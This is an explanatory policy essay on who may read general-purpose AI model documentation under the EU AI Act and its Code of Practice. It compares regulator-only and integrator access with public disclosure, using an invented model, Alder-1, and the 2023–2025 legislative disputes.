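# Public disclosure versus regulator-only access for general-purpose AI model documentation

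## Who can see model documentation under the EU rules

General-purpose AI models, such as the large models behind chatbots and image generators, can do a wide range of tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. Model documentation describes a model's design, the data and computing power used to train it, the energy the training used, and the uses its developer intends. In the European Union, the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) governs who may read this documentation. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and they specify in some detail which information each group receives. Most of the documentation goes to public authorities and to companies that build on the model, and very little goes to anyone else. California, by contrast, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models.

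A provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for money or free of charge. A downstream provider, also called an integrator, builds a general-purpose model into its own AI system. For example, a firm might sell note-taking software for doctors that runs on another company's language model. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the providers of general-purpose models. The member states also have their own AI regulators, the national competent authorities, which deal mostly with finished AI systems and only occasionally need information about the models inside them.

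Many people who rely on a model fall into none of these groups. In its FAQ, the European Commission gives the example of an employer that buys its staff licences for a model already on the EU market. The employer is not a provider and is not building an AI system, so it has the same access to model documentation as any member of the public.

A provider's duties depend on how much computing power was used to train the model, usually measured in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training. As a working test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model is one "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable models, and the provider takes on extra duties. The provider can contest that presumption,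 and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold.

### The channels in Article 53

The documentation duties come from *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026. Point (a) of its first paragraph covers the authorities. A provider must draw up technical documentation, keep it current, and hand it over to the AI Office and the national authorities when they request it. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents. The general part covers the tasks the model is for, the acceptable use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters (the adjustable values that a model learns in training), the formats of inputs and outputs, and the licence. A more detailed part follows:

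- the design of the model and of its training, with the main choices and the reasons for them
- the data: type, origin, number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected and cleaned it, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and for bias
- the computing power and time that training took
- the model's energy consumption, known or estimated

Point (b) requires that downstream providers receive enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII sets the minimum list. It repeats the general items from the authorities' list almost word for word and adds practical ones, such as how the model works with outside hardware and software and how long an input it accepts. It also covers the type and origin of the data and how it was curated. It omits computing power, training time, energy use, the number of data points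 and the reasons behind design choices. It also omits evaluation results, which point (a) expressly includes in the authorities' file. Downstream providers might still get some of this information, since the annex is only a minimum and a company can hardly understand a model's limitations without knowing how it performed in tests. But they would have to argue for it, and point (b) keeps the model provider's trade secrets protected.

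Point (d) requires every provider to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office. Point (c) requires a policy for complying with copyright law, but providers don't have to publish it. In *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, Margoni and King (2026) read Article 53 as a tiered arrangement in which sensitive information goes to narrower audiences. They describe the training-content summary as the only proactive disclosure the article directs at the general public. That seems right, since nothing else in the article requires providers to tell the public anything about how they made the model.

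Points (a) and (b) do not apply to providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters, architecture and usage information public, unless the model carries systemic risk. Under Article 78, authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information, request only what is strictly necessary, and delete the information once they no longer need it.

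Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, whatever their names, so a version released in late 2026 can still fall within the grace period. Outsiders may lack the technical details to tell. The AI Office has begun requesting information about models already under the rules. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

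### One model, row by row

The annexes list the topics to document but don't specify how precise the information must be or whether every recipient gets the same version. Most of that detail comes from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Article 53 allows providers to rely on such a code to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the documentation duties.

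*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter*, by Oliver and Bommasani, includes a template called the Model Documentation Form. Each row covers one piece of information, and crosses in three columns show whether it is intended for the AI Office, national competent authorities or downstream providers. The form has no column for the public.

Take an invented model, Alder-1. Its provider trained it with 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations over about 80 days, on 1.3 × 10¹³ tokens (the word fragments in which developers count text). It has 300 billion parameters. Filling in the Form for Alder-1 gives the following, where a dash means that the recipient does not get the item:

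| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computation used for training | 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁵ operations | – |
| Training time | 80 days, plus the total in chip-days | 1 to 3 months | – |
| Amount of training data | 1.3 × 10¹³ tokens | 1 × 10¹³ tokens | – |
| Number of parameters | 3.0 × 10¹¹ | 100 to 500 billion | 100 to 500 billion |
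| Energy used for training | 1.7 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours | 1.7 × 10⁴ megawatt-hours | – |
| Methods for addressing bias in the data | description | description | – |
| Data curation methods | description | description | description |
| Acceptable use policy | link or copy | link or copy | link or copy |

The Form's row on computation gives different readers different amounts of detail about the same figure. The AI Office can ask for it to two significant digits. A national authority can get only the order of magnitude, so a model that took half as much computation as Alder-1 would have the same entry. Integrators and the public get nothing. For parameters, only the AI Office can get the exact count, while integrators and national authorities get the same range. Giving integrators only a range is a little surprising, because Annex XII lists the "number of parameters" among the things they must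 receive and doesn't mention ranges.

Unlike with computation, both sets of authorities receive the same figure for energy use, in megawatt-hours and to two significant digits, along with a description of how the provider measured or estimated it. Annex XI lets a provider that does not know its energy use estimate it from the computing resources used. A national regulator given such an estimate and the method behind it could presumably reverse the calculation and get a better estimate of the computation than the rounded number in the computation row.

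Even the AI Office may not be able to compare different providers' energy figures reliably. Article 53 empowers the Commission to set a common measurement method so that documentation is comparable between providers. According to Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, an internal Commission document listed the energy methodology among the rules to de-prioritise that year. Without a common method, each provider describes its own, and a provider that cannot get the necessary information from the company that runs its hardware may enter "N/A".

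All three recipients get the description of data curation, which explains in a recommended 300 words how the provider cleaned, filtered and converted the raw material. It is the most informative item about training that an integrator receives. Only the authorities receive the neighbouring rows, which cover how the provider obtained and selected the data and what it did to detect illegal content or address bias. A company building a recruitment tool on Alder-1 would learn in outline how the provider filtered its text, but would have to ask separately whether the provider had tried to address bias in it.

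The acceptable use policy, which sets out what customers may not do with the model, also has a cross in every column. The columns hardly matter here, because a provider can fill in the row with a link, and if the link leads to a public web page, anyone can already read the policy.

The columns also do not show how the information is delivered. Providers should give integrators their share proactively, but the authorities get theirs only on request. Every request comes from the AI Office, so a national authority that needs information has to ask the Office to obtain it. Oliver and Bommasani add that a request will state its legal basis and purpose, and will cover only items strictly necessary for the authority's task at that moment. A cross in the first column therefore does not mean that the AI Office holds the information. The provider may hold the completed Form for years without any official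 reading it (signatories must keep each version until ten years after the model reached the market).

National regulators typically request model documentation when a high-risk AI system, such as one used in hiring, runs on another company's model. If the same company makes both the model and the system, the AI Office has had sole charge of the system since July 2026, with exceptions for some high-risk areas, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*.

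### "Encouraged to consider"

Measure 1.2 of the Transparency chapter covers both how signatories pass the information on and what they publish. Signatories commit to "publicly disclose" only contact information, normally on their website, so that the AI Office and downstream providers can request access to the documentation. The public has no right to request access this way.

The measure requires providers to give the AI Office the latest version of the information it requests, within the period stated in the request. Integrators get the items in their column, plus further information on request if they need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. The provider has 14 days to answer, barring exceptional circumstances. An integrator would probably struggle to show that it needs the exact number of training operations, but a request for evaluation results or known biases seems plausible.

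Signatories are "encouraged to consider whether the documented information can be disclosed" to the public, in whole or in part, to promote public transparency.

Almost every other sentence in the measure has the form "Signatories will", but this one only encourages signatories to consider publishing. A signatory that considers it and decides against it has done all that the sentence encourages, and one that never considers it has broken no commitment. Signatories have no deadline for deciding, no duty to record the decision or give reasons, and no part of the Form that they must publish if they see no objection. The AI Office would therefore have nothing to check or enforce. It could not rely on the Act instead, because the provisions that the chapter implements, points (a) and (b) of Article 53, concern only authorities and integrators. The encouragement does not extend to providers that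 did not sign the Code.

The Form's columns set the least a provider must share, and the provider may publish any row it likes. No other party has that freedom. Oliver and Bommasani note that everyone who receives information from the Form must respect its confidentiality, particularly that of trade secrets. An integrator or an AI Office official who thinks a provider's confidential notes on data curation should be public therefore cannot publish them on their own initiative.

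### Models with systemic risk

Alder-1 took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, so the Act presumes that it carries systemic risk and requires additional documentation. The difference between what the AI Office sees and what the public sees is greatest for these additional documents.

Section 2 of Annex XI requires providers of these models to document their evaluation methods and results, their adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and the architecture of the surrounding system. The Code implements these requirements, along with the Act's separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, through two main documents. The Framework is the provider's general plan for managing systemic risk. The Model Report applies that plan to one model and explains why the provider thinks the remaining risk is acceptable. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety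 and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out what each document contains and who receives it.

A Model Report is a substantial thing. It has to contain:

- a detailed justification for accepting the risk, including the safety margins, and the conditions under which that justification would stop holding
- all evaluation results that bear on systemic risk, with an account of how the provider ran and scored each test, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each
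- the safety and security measures in place, with the limitations of the safety measures
- any available reports by independent evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow
- an outline of how the provider means to develop the model over the next six months, and of new training techniques or architectures that change the overall risk picture

Much of the report would interest competitors, and some of it attackers, but Measure 7.7 requires signatories to give the AI Office access to it "without redactions", except where national security law demands them. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, whereas the Form is provided on request. A signatory that the AI Office considers to be acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days longer if it immediately sends an interim version with its justification for going ahead and any changes to the wider risk picture.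 Signatories must also give the AI Office the unredacted Framework within five business days of approving it internally. National authorities and integrators do not appear as recipients of either document.

In addition to the report, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, its integration into AI systems, the evaluations and the safety measures under Measure 10.1, which the AI Office can request. They must also be able to reconstruct their key decisions on risk if the Office asks.

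Measure 10.2 commits signatories to publishing a summarised version of their Framework and Model Reports "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". This commitment has considerable limits, but it is stronger than the encouragement in Measure 1.2. A published summary of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safety and security measures.

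Samwald and colleagues do not specify who judges whether publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory judges first. The condition seems open to two readings. On a generous reading, some summary is nearly always necessary, because outside researchers nearly always help to assess risk and cannot do so without information. On a narrow reading, publication is necessary only when somebody outside has to act, for instance when integrators or users need a warning, because the AI Office already has the full report and can do the assessing itself. The wording is compatible with both readings, and "insofar" allows the same dispute over every paragraph of a summary. The measure also sets no deadline for publication, while Measure 7.7 sets time limits in business days.

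A signatory then takes out of the summary whatever would undermine its safety or security measures, and whatever it needs to remove "to protect sensitive commercial information". Signatories are not required to mark the gaps, so only the AI Office, which has the full report, could see what is missing.

Last, a provider need not publish a summary of the Model Report for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Suppose the provider of Alder-1 later releases a smaller Alder-1 Mini. It scores no higher than Alder-1 on the relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The provider foresees no materially different way for it to cause large-scale harm, and knows of nothing in its design that would make it materially riskier. The Mini is then exempt. The AI Office still receives a report on it, including the provider's reasons for claiming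 the exemption, and can check the claim even though the public can't. The reference model doesn't need a Model Report. It can be a model that was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, as long as the signatory knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The exemption applies to a signatory's Framework only if all of its models qualify.

One public record does not depend on the provider's judgement. *Article 52*, in the European Commission's text, requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets the condition for systemic risk, or once it becomes known that it will. The Commission must ensure that a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk is published and kept up to date, again without prejudice to trade secrets. The list only has to identify the models. However, a model normally enters the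 category when its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, though the Commission can also designate one below that threshold. A reader who found Alder-1 on the list could therefore reasonably guess that its training compute, which the Form reserves for the authorities, was above 10²⁵ operations.

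## The case for publishing model documentation

In 2023 the European Parliament proposed that providers enter much of this information in a public database, but the negotiators of the AI Act dropped the database. The Code of Practice prompted a similar dispute in 2024 and 2025 over whether providers of models with systemic risk should publish their Frameworks and Model Reports. Academics, civil society groups and an authors' organisation argued for publication at various stages, but they differed considerably over what should be made public.

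### Parliament's database

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its amendments to the Commission's proposal for the Act (European Parliament, 2024). Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023), in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, give the vote as 499 in favour and 28 against, with 93 abstentions. One amendment added an Article 28b on "foundation models", then the usual term for roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

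Under Article 28b, a provider had to write technical documentation and instructions for downstream providers, and keep the documentation available to national authorities for ten years. If the model generated text, images or other content, the provider also had to publish a summary of the copyrighted material it had used in training. Those duties resemble the ones in today's Article 53. Point (g) of the second paragraph has no counterpart there. It required every provider to register its model in an EU database, with the information listed in Section C of Annex VIII:

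- the data sources used to develop the model
- its capabilities and limitations, including the foreseeable risks, what the provider had done about them, and which risks remained and why the provider could not mitigate them
- the resources used in training, including computing power and training time
- its performance, including on public or industry benchmarks
- the results of internal and external testing
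- the member states where the model was on the market

The entry also had to include the model's trade name and the provider's contact details.

The natural reading of the text is that anyone could have looked up all this information. Article 60, which set up the database, made its contents "freely available to the public", easy to navigate and machine-readable. This rule covered everything in the database, and Article 28b required the Section C information to go into "the EU database referred to in Article 60". The untidy drafting leaves some doubt, because Article 60 described the database as one for high-risk AI systems, and its paragraphs on what goes into it mention only Sections A and B of the annex, which concern those systems. Section C also cites the wrong point of Article 28b.

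Section C had no exception for trade secrets. It also did not specify how detailed the descriptions had to be, so a provider could probably have kept them fairly general.

The table compares Parliament's text with the rules that now apply.

| Information | Parliament's text, June 2023 | The Act and the Code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sources of training data | public database | published summary; more detail for authorities |
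| Capabilities and limitations | public database | authorities and integrators |
| Risks that remain after mitigation | public database | AI Office, for models with systemic risk; conditional public summary |
| Computing power and training time | public database | AI Office, with rounded figures for national authorities |
| Test results | public database | authorities |

Parliament's text would have let anyone look up how much computing power was used to train Alder-1, the invented model from the previous section, and how long the training took. Even integrators can't look up this information under the Code.

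Parliament also wanted tiers of disclosure, but with a good deal more in the public tier. The provider would keep the full technical documentation for authorities to inspect. For high-risk AI systems, another amendment required authorities to treat whatever they obtained from companies as a trade secret.

It also applied to many more models, because Parliament's text had no computing-power threshold and expressly covered open-source models. A small team releasing a modest open model would have had to file the same entry as a company the size of Google. That seems a lot to require of a small project, and the Act's later division into ordinary models and models with systemic risk handles the problem better.

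### The December 2023 compromise

By the end of November 2023 the negotiations had stalled over foundation models. According to Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (Stanford CRFM, 2023), Parliament considered requirements necessary, the Commission had proposed two tiers, and the member states were divided, with France, Germany and Italy favouring "mandatory self-regulation". The French developer Mistral AI had complained loudly about the compliance burden.

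A December negotiating text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, already has the structure of today's Article 53, with technical documentation for authorities on request, information for integrators and a published summary of the training content. It also includes the public list of models with systemic risk. Its articles on providers' duties no longer require registration in a public database, and the accompanying recitals give no reason for the change. Most of the technical information from Parliament's Section C, such as computing power and training time, now appears in an annex for the authorities.

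Parliament did gain a broader published summary. Its own text had limited the summary to copyrighted material used to train generative models, while the compromise covered all training content for every general-purpose model. Providers would no longer have to work out which of their billions of documents were under copyright, and readers would learn about the rest of the data too. Parliament's negotiators also proposed a recital under which the summary would be "comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", for example by naming the main databases and archives and describing the other sources in prose.

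The December annex would have required providers to give integrators the number of data points and an account of how they obtained and selected their data. Annex XII of the final Act requires neither.

### "Transparency for whom?"

When the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, published a systematic comparison of the final text with the earlier proposals. They went through the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and its annexes, and wrote down each requirement with a short label. They then sorted the requirements in three ways:

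- whether a provider has to disclose information or take some other action, such as securing the model against theft
- for disclosures, whether the recipient is the EU and national governments, downstream providers or the public
- which providers the requirement applies to, depending on whether the model is open and whether it carries systemic risk

They did the same for Parliament's text of June 2023 and for a compromise that Stanford researchers had themselves proposed in December 2023.

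By one count, the Act contains 25 requirements. Most are for disclosure to governments or downstream providers, and in most cases both receive the same information, although the Code has since made the two versions differ. Only one requirement, the training-content summary, involves the public. The other two texts emphasized disclosure to the public.

The disclosures in the three texts are largely the same apart from who receives them. The negotiators kept most of what Parliament wanted providers to document but changed who could read it. Bommasani and colleagues ask "Transparency for whom?" and argue that it is much less obvious how information will lead to action or accountability when only a small group sees it.

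They had discussed the Act extensively with EU legislators and favoured public disclosure in their own proposal, so they were not neutral. Rishi Bommasani later became a vice-chair of the working group that wrote the Code's Transparency chapter, and he also helps lead an annual index that scores developers on how much they disclose. A footnote in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records both roles. These ties have little effect on the main finding, since anyone can check it against Article 53, and Margoni and King reached the same conclusion about that article. But the count weights every requirement equally. A summary of everything a model was trained on is more useful to most readers than a release date, so "one in 25" understates the public's share.

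A later paper, *Foundation Models and the EU AI Act*, counts 31 requirements instead of 25. It classes 87% of them as disclosures and again finds only one that reaches the public. Its abstract does not explain the higher number, but the whole increase seems to be in disclosures. The percentage implies 27 disclosures and four requirements to take action. The 2024 post lists five requirements to take action (model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting, cybersecurity and copyright compliance), which would leave 20 disclosures. The most likely explanation is that the researchers divided some of the annexes' longer items more finely. For instance, a single point in Annex XI covers both computing power and training time, and could count as one requirement or two. They may also have reclassified incident reporting as a disclosure, since it consists of giving information to the authorities.

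Bommasani and colleagues point out two other omissions. The Act does not give independent researchers access to models, although the EU's Digital Services Act provides for researcher access. It also does not set up a way for users and other outsiders to report harm. Both measures would give outsiders some information that does not depend on what the provider chooses to write.

### Publication in the drafts of the Code

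The Act left the details to the Code of Practice, so the question of publication came up again. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates the first draft to 14 November 2024 and the second to 19 December.

Even the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) offered the public very little access to ordinary model documentation. It included a sentence encouraging signatories to consider publishing the documentation, and that sentence is almost unchanged in Measure 1.2 of the final Code.

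The dispute was about models with systemic risk. Measure 22 of the first draft committed signatories to publishing their safety frameworks and their reports on individual models, which the final Code calls Frameworks and Model Reports. Signatories could redact information that would substantially increase systemic risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". The drafters reasoned that the science of assessing these risks was still young, and that downstream providers, the AI Office and the public would be better able to understand and reduce the risks if they could read the documents. They were not certain, and asked for comments on which kinds of publication might increase risk instead of reducing it, and on how much work the measure would create for companies that already published something similar.

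The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) explains that the commitment was revised after providers called publishing Model Reports overly burdensome and said it went beyond the Act. It presents permission to redact commercial information as part of the concession, but the first draft had already allowed this in nearly the same words. The new concession was that a signatory could instead publish a model card or system card, a document in which a developer describes a new model or product, usually with some test results and safeguards. Most large developers were already publishing these.

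The second draft was stricter than the first in other respects because it set deadlines, though only as "potential" performance indicators. A signatory would publish a new version of its Framework within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office, and a Model Report within five days of releasing the model in the EU. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, has no performance indicators.

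Andrews (2025), in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reports that throughout the process industry groups largely considered the Code too restrictive, while civil society groups and safety advocates thought the drafters gave in too easily to technology companies. Lawmakers who had negotiated the Act protested that the third draft let providers choose whether to assess various risks to fundamental rights and democracy. That choice also affects publication, because a provider that has not assessed a risk has no findings about it to publish.

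### The dispute of July 2025

On 3 July 2025, a week before the Code came out, the Commission presented the main changes in the final version at an online meeting for participants. One change was to delete the provisions on public transparency, on the ground that they had no legal basis in the Act.

The next day, the European Writers' Council (2025) published a joint open letter in a post titled *Code of Practice*. The other signatories were the Centre for AI & Digital Humanism, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, Pour Demain, SaferAI, The Future Society and four individuals, including the legal scholars Giulia Gentile and Karine Caunes. The signatories asked the Commission to return to the second or third draft on this point, so the third draft must still have contained a commitment they could accept.

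Much of the letter responds to the claim about legal basis, with arguments that vary in strength. The coalition cites Article 1 of the Act, which lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the Act's purposes, and Article 169 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, which mentions consumers' right to information. Both are general aims, and neither requires companies to publish anything. The coalition also relies on Article 95, under which codes should include elements of the EU's ethical guidelines and promote AI literacy. But Article 95 concerns codes of conduct, which are separate from the codes of practice for general-purpose models.

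The coalition has a better argument under Article 56, which provides that a code of practice should cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risk, "including the documentation thereof", in proportion to the risks. A code could plausibly require publishing a Model Report as one of those measures if doing so helps people assess or manage the risks. The coalition therefore works through a proportionality test.

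First, it argues that publication is an appropriate means because outsiders who know about a risk can find flaws in the provider's assessment, develop countermeasures and prepare defences. Second, it argues that publication is necessary because nothing less would inform citizens about risks that companies expose them to without their consent. Third, it argues that the benefits clearly exceed the costs because the provider must write the documents for the AI Office anyway.

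The second step depends on how one describes the aim. Informing the public requires publication, but there are other ways to manage systemic risk, such as giving selected researchers confidential access, and the letter does not discuss them. On the third step, the coalition is right that publication requires no new information, but the AI Office receives Model Reports without redactions. A provider would have to prepare a redacted version for the public and defend what it had removed, though this would be a small amount of work compared with writing the report.

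As a fallback, the coalition proposed that providers give the documents to anyone who requested them. It said this would have much the same effect as publication, because anyone who obtained a document could discuss it in public.

Members of the European Parliament also complained. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* that a cross-party group sent the Commission written questions objecting to "the last-minute removal of key areas of the code of practice", including public transparency. According to Andrews, the group included Brando Benifei, who had been one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, and Axel Voss, Michael McNamara, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak.

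The Code released on 10 July contains a conditional commitment to publish, in Measure 10.2, so "removal" was too strong a word for the final text. Either the drafters restored part of the commitment during the last week, or the critics described a drastic narrowing as a deletion. The summary in MLex's *Civil society, academics ask to enhance transparency in EU code* (2025) refers to measures that the final version had "limited", which fits the second explanation slightly better.

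It was still a large change. The second draft required signatories to publish the documents or something similar and to have a reason for leaving anything out, whereas the final Code requires them to publish only a summary, and only if there is a reason to do so. That condition answers the objection about legal basis, however, because it ties publication to assessing and mitigating systemic risk, which the Act explicitly requires of these providers. The coalition had made a similar argument but got a much weaker commitment than it wanted.

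Some of those who had complained accepted the result. CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reports that Benifei and McNamara welcomed the Code and called on all providers to sign and implement it in full, while acknowledging that lobbying had shaped the drafting. Benifei told Andrews that model providers had obtained "important concessions" and therefore had no excuse not to comply. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, still found the Code too prescriptive.

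### Finding errors

These disputes produced several arguments for publication, each relying on different readers. Perhaps the most practical is that outsiders will notice mistakes that a provider and a regulator have both missed. The coalition makes this argument about Model Reports, and the first draft of the Code also relies on it. When there is no established method for measuring a risk, it helps to have more people examine the methods in use.

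Suppose the provider of Alder-1 concludes in its Model Report that the model would give little help to a criminal hacker, because it refused nearly all the requests in a test. A security researcher reading the report might point out that the test measured how often Alder-1 refuses, and that people often find ways around refusals. To learn what the model can do, the provider would have to test a version that doesn't refuse. An official at the AI Office might notice this too, but the Office has limited staff, who have to cover every kind of risk, and the outside researcher may have spent years on this one.

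Publishing documentation can help correct mistakes even if few people read it, because one competent reader is enough to find an error. But that reader needs time and funding, and must be able to get the provider or the AI Office to respond.

It also needs detail, because the researcher in the example has to know how the provider ran and scored the test. The summaries in Measure 10.2 need only contain "high-level descriptions" of the results, which would probably not reveal the problem. Parliament's database might not have revealed it either, since Section C required a description of test results but didn't mention methods. For this purpose, publishing long documents about a few models is more useful than publishing short ones about every model. Confidential access for independent researchers could achieve much of the same, if they were free to report what they found.

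### Using one's rights

For authors, the most important argument is that people cannot use their rights without certain facts. Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rightsholders reserve their works against text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that model training depends on. A developer that wants to mine a reserved work needs permission, unless an exception for scientific research applies. But a novelist who has reserved her rights cannot easily find out whether a developer respected the reservation.

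Under the first draft of the Code, signatories would publish the names of the crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for training, and explain how these respond to robots.txt, the file in which a website lists what crawlers should not access. A publisher that knows a crawler's name can search its server records for that crawler's visits. The draft also encouraged signatories to name a contact for complaints.

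The training-content summary is of limited use here. If it follows the approach in Parliament's recital, a novelist may learn that the provider used a certain archive of books, but she would then have to find out whether the archive contains her novel. Few authors will do this for each model on the market. In practice, publishers, lawyers and the organisations that collect royalties for authors would read the summaries, so the argument holds to the extent that authors have such representatives.

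The coalition extends the argument to everyone a model affects. It argues that people need information to make informed decisions and to exercise their right to an effective remedy. For example, a job applicant rejected by a recruitment tool that runs on Alder-1 might suspect bias, but only the authorities can see the Form's row on bias in the training data.

Publishing that row would give her only limited help. For an individual complaint, the tool's documentation matters more than the model's. She would first have to know that the tool runs on Alder-1, and even then the row would describe the model's data in general, while her complaint is about a decision by one system that another company built and configured. Her lawyer or an equality body could still use the row as background and as a reason to demand more from the company that made the tool.

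### Comparing models

Publication also lets buyers choose between models and lets researchers study the whole industry. Several governments have adopted a version of this argument. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) quotes Canada's voluntary code for generative AI, whose signatories commit to publishing enough information "to allow consumers to make informed decisions" and to let experts judge whether developers have dealt with the risks. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority points out that consumer law already requires some transparency from these developers. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024) examines six policies from Canada, the EU, the US and the G7 that include transparency requirements for developers.

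In the EU, an employer deciding whether to license Alder-1 or a competing model has to rely on what the two providers choose to publish. Each provider can choose tests on which its model does well, so the employer may have two favourable documents that it cannot compare.

Parliament's database would have been well suited to this. Every provider would have filled in the same fields, and Article 60 required structured data in a standard format, so anyone could have downloaded and sorted all the entries. In Commitment 20 of the Code's second draft, signatories also agree to use reporting templates that make it as easy as possible to compare results from different providers and analyse them automatically, but this documentation is for the AI Office and the national authorities.

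A common form is not enough, though, because providers also have to measure things the same way, and they still have no common method for measuring energy use.

The argument relies on readers understanding the numbers. Researchers will, and a large bank may employ people who do. Most small firms won't have such staff, and would depend on journalists, consultants or ranking sites to turn the documents into advice. Buyers use technical information about many other products this way, so this isn't a serious objection, but the benefit to ordinary buyers depends on whether someone finds it worthwhile to interpret the documents for them.

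### Checking the regulator

Finally, publication would let people judge how well the AI Office does its job. When the Office receives a Model Report, it decides whether to ask questions, demand changes or do nothing. If it accepts a poor report because it is short of staff or reluctant to confront a powerful company, hardly anyone outside would have the information to notice. Bommasani and colleagues raised this accountability problem about disclosures that only a few people can see.

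The readers would be journalists, members of parliament, campaign groups and sometimes courts. They would need to know what the provider told the Office and what the Office did in response, but they would not need to understand every evaluation. A provider's published report covers only what the provider said. If a Model Report has an obvious gap and the model stays on the market, readers cannot tell from the report whether the Office ignored the gap or sent the provider a stern private letter.

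Parliament's text of June 2023 applied the EU's law on public access to documents to whatever the AI Office held. People can use that law to request documents, but an institution can refuse in order to protect commercial interests, and a provider would no doubt have asked the Office to refuse.

Parliament encountered this problem on a small scale in the July 2025 dispute. Andrews reports that the members complained, in their questions to the Commission, that Parliament had not been consulted on the final changes to the Code, while most providers had reportedly received the full text. The companies the Code was meant to govern apparently knew more about it than the legislators responsible for checking that it carried out their law.

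## The case for restricting documentation to authorities and integrators

In November 2023, when negotiations had stalled, Italy, France and Germany set out an alternative to Parliament's proposal in a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*. The three governments opposed statutory duties for foundation models, but they did not ask for secrecy or mention trade secrets in the paper. The arguments for keeping documentation from the public came mainly from companies and their trade associations, while experts were drafting the Code.

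### Model cards, but for whom?

The governments wanted the Act to regulate uses of AI, not the technology. For foundation models, they rejected "un-tested norms" and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". The mandatory part was the model card, which developers would have to write and make available for each foundation model. In it, they would describe how the model works, its capabilities and its limits. The governments' examples from industry practice were the number of parameters, intended use, potential limitations, results of bias studies, and red-teaming (adversarial testing).

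The governments did not specify who would be able to read the cards. The cards were to follow best practices among developers, and developers who wrote model cards at the time usually put them online, which suggests public access. But the governments also wanted self-regulation to ensure "the necessary transparency and flow of information in the value chain", which sounds more like information for customers.

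Later that month the Council's Spanish presidency circulated a compromise text, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), to the member states. The duty to write technical documentation has a footnote about adding a recital on "the possibility to use model cards". The article doesn't name a recipient for the documentation, but it uses the words "publicly available" only for the training-content summary. So the presidency seems to have seen model cards as one way to write the technical documentation. It was combining many positions, though, and the footnote doesn't show what the three governments had in mind.

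The joint paper therefore seems to leave the question of publication open. If the cards had been public, anyone could have read the parameter count and bias test results of Alder-1, the invented model from earlier sections. The Code does not require Alder-1's provider to publish either one.

A developer whose model card gave little detail would have faced little risk at first, because the governments wanted sanctions only after developers had repeatedly failed to correct breaches. They did want the authority to make any suspected violation public. Their stated reasons were mostly about competition. According to The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*, they feared that a code binding only the major, mostly American providers would reduce trust in smaller European ones.

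### What companies said about the drafts

Before drafting of the code began, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) published a paper, *The AIA Code of Practice*, in which the lawyers Padova and Thess (2024) asked for trade secret protection and for a code that added no obligations to those in the Act. They did not discuss publishing model documentation.

The first draft, with its commitment to publish safety frameworks and model reports, drew sharper reactions. Heiber and Torres (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected to "extensive publication mandates" and warned that companies might have to disclose trade secrets to competitors, including Chinese ones. CCIA Europe's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) predicted that the second draft would harm trade secrets and model security. It also complained that the drafters had revived ideas that legislators had rejected,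 citing mandatory third-party assessment and lighter treatment of small developers but not the public database, which would have been a good example.

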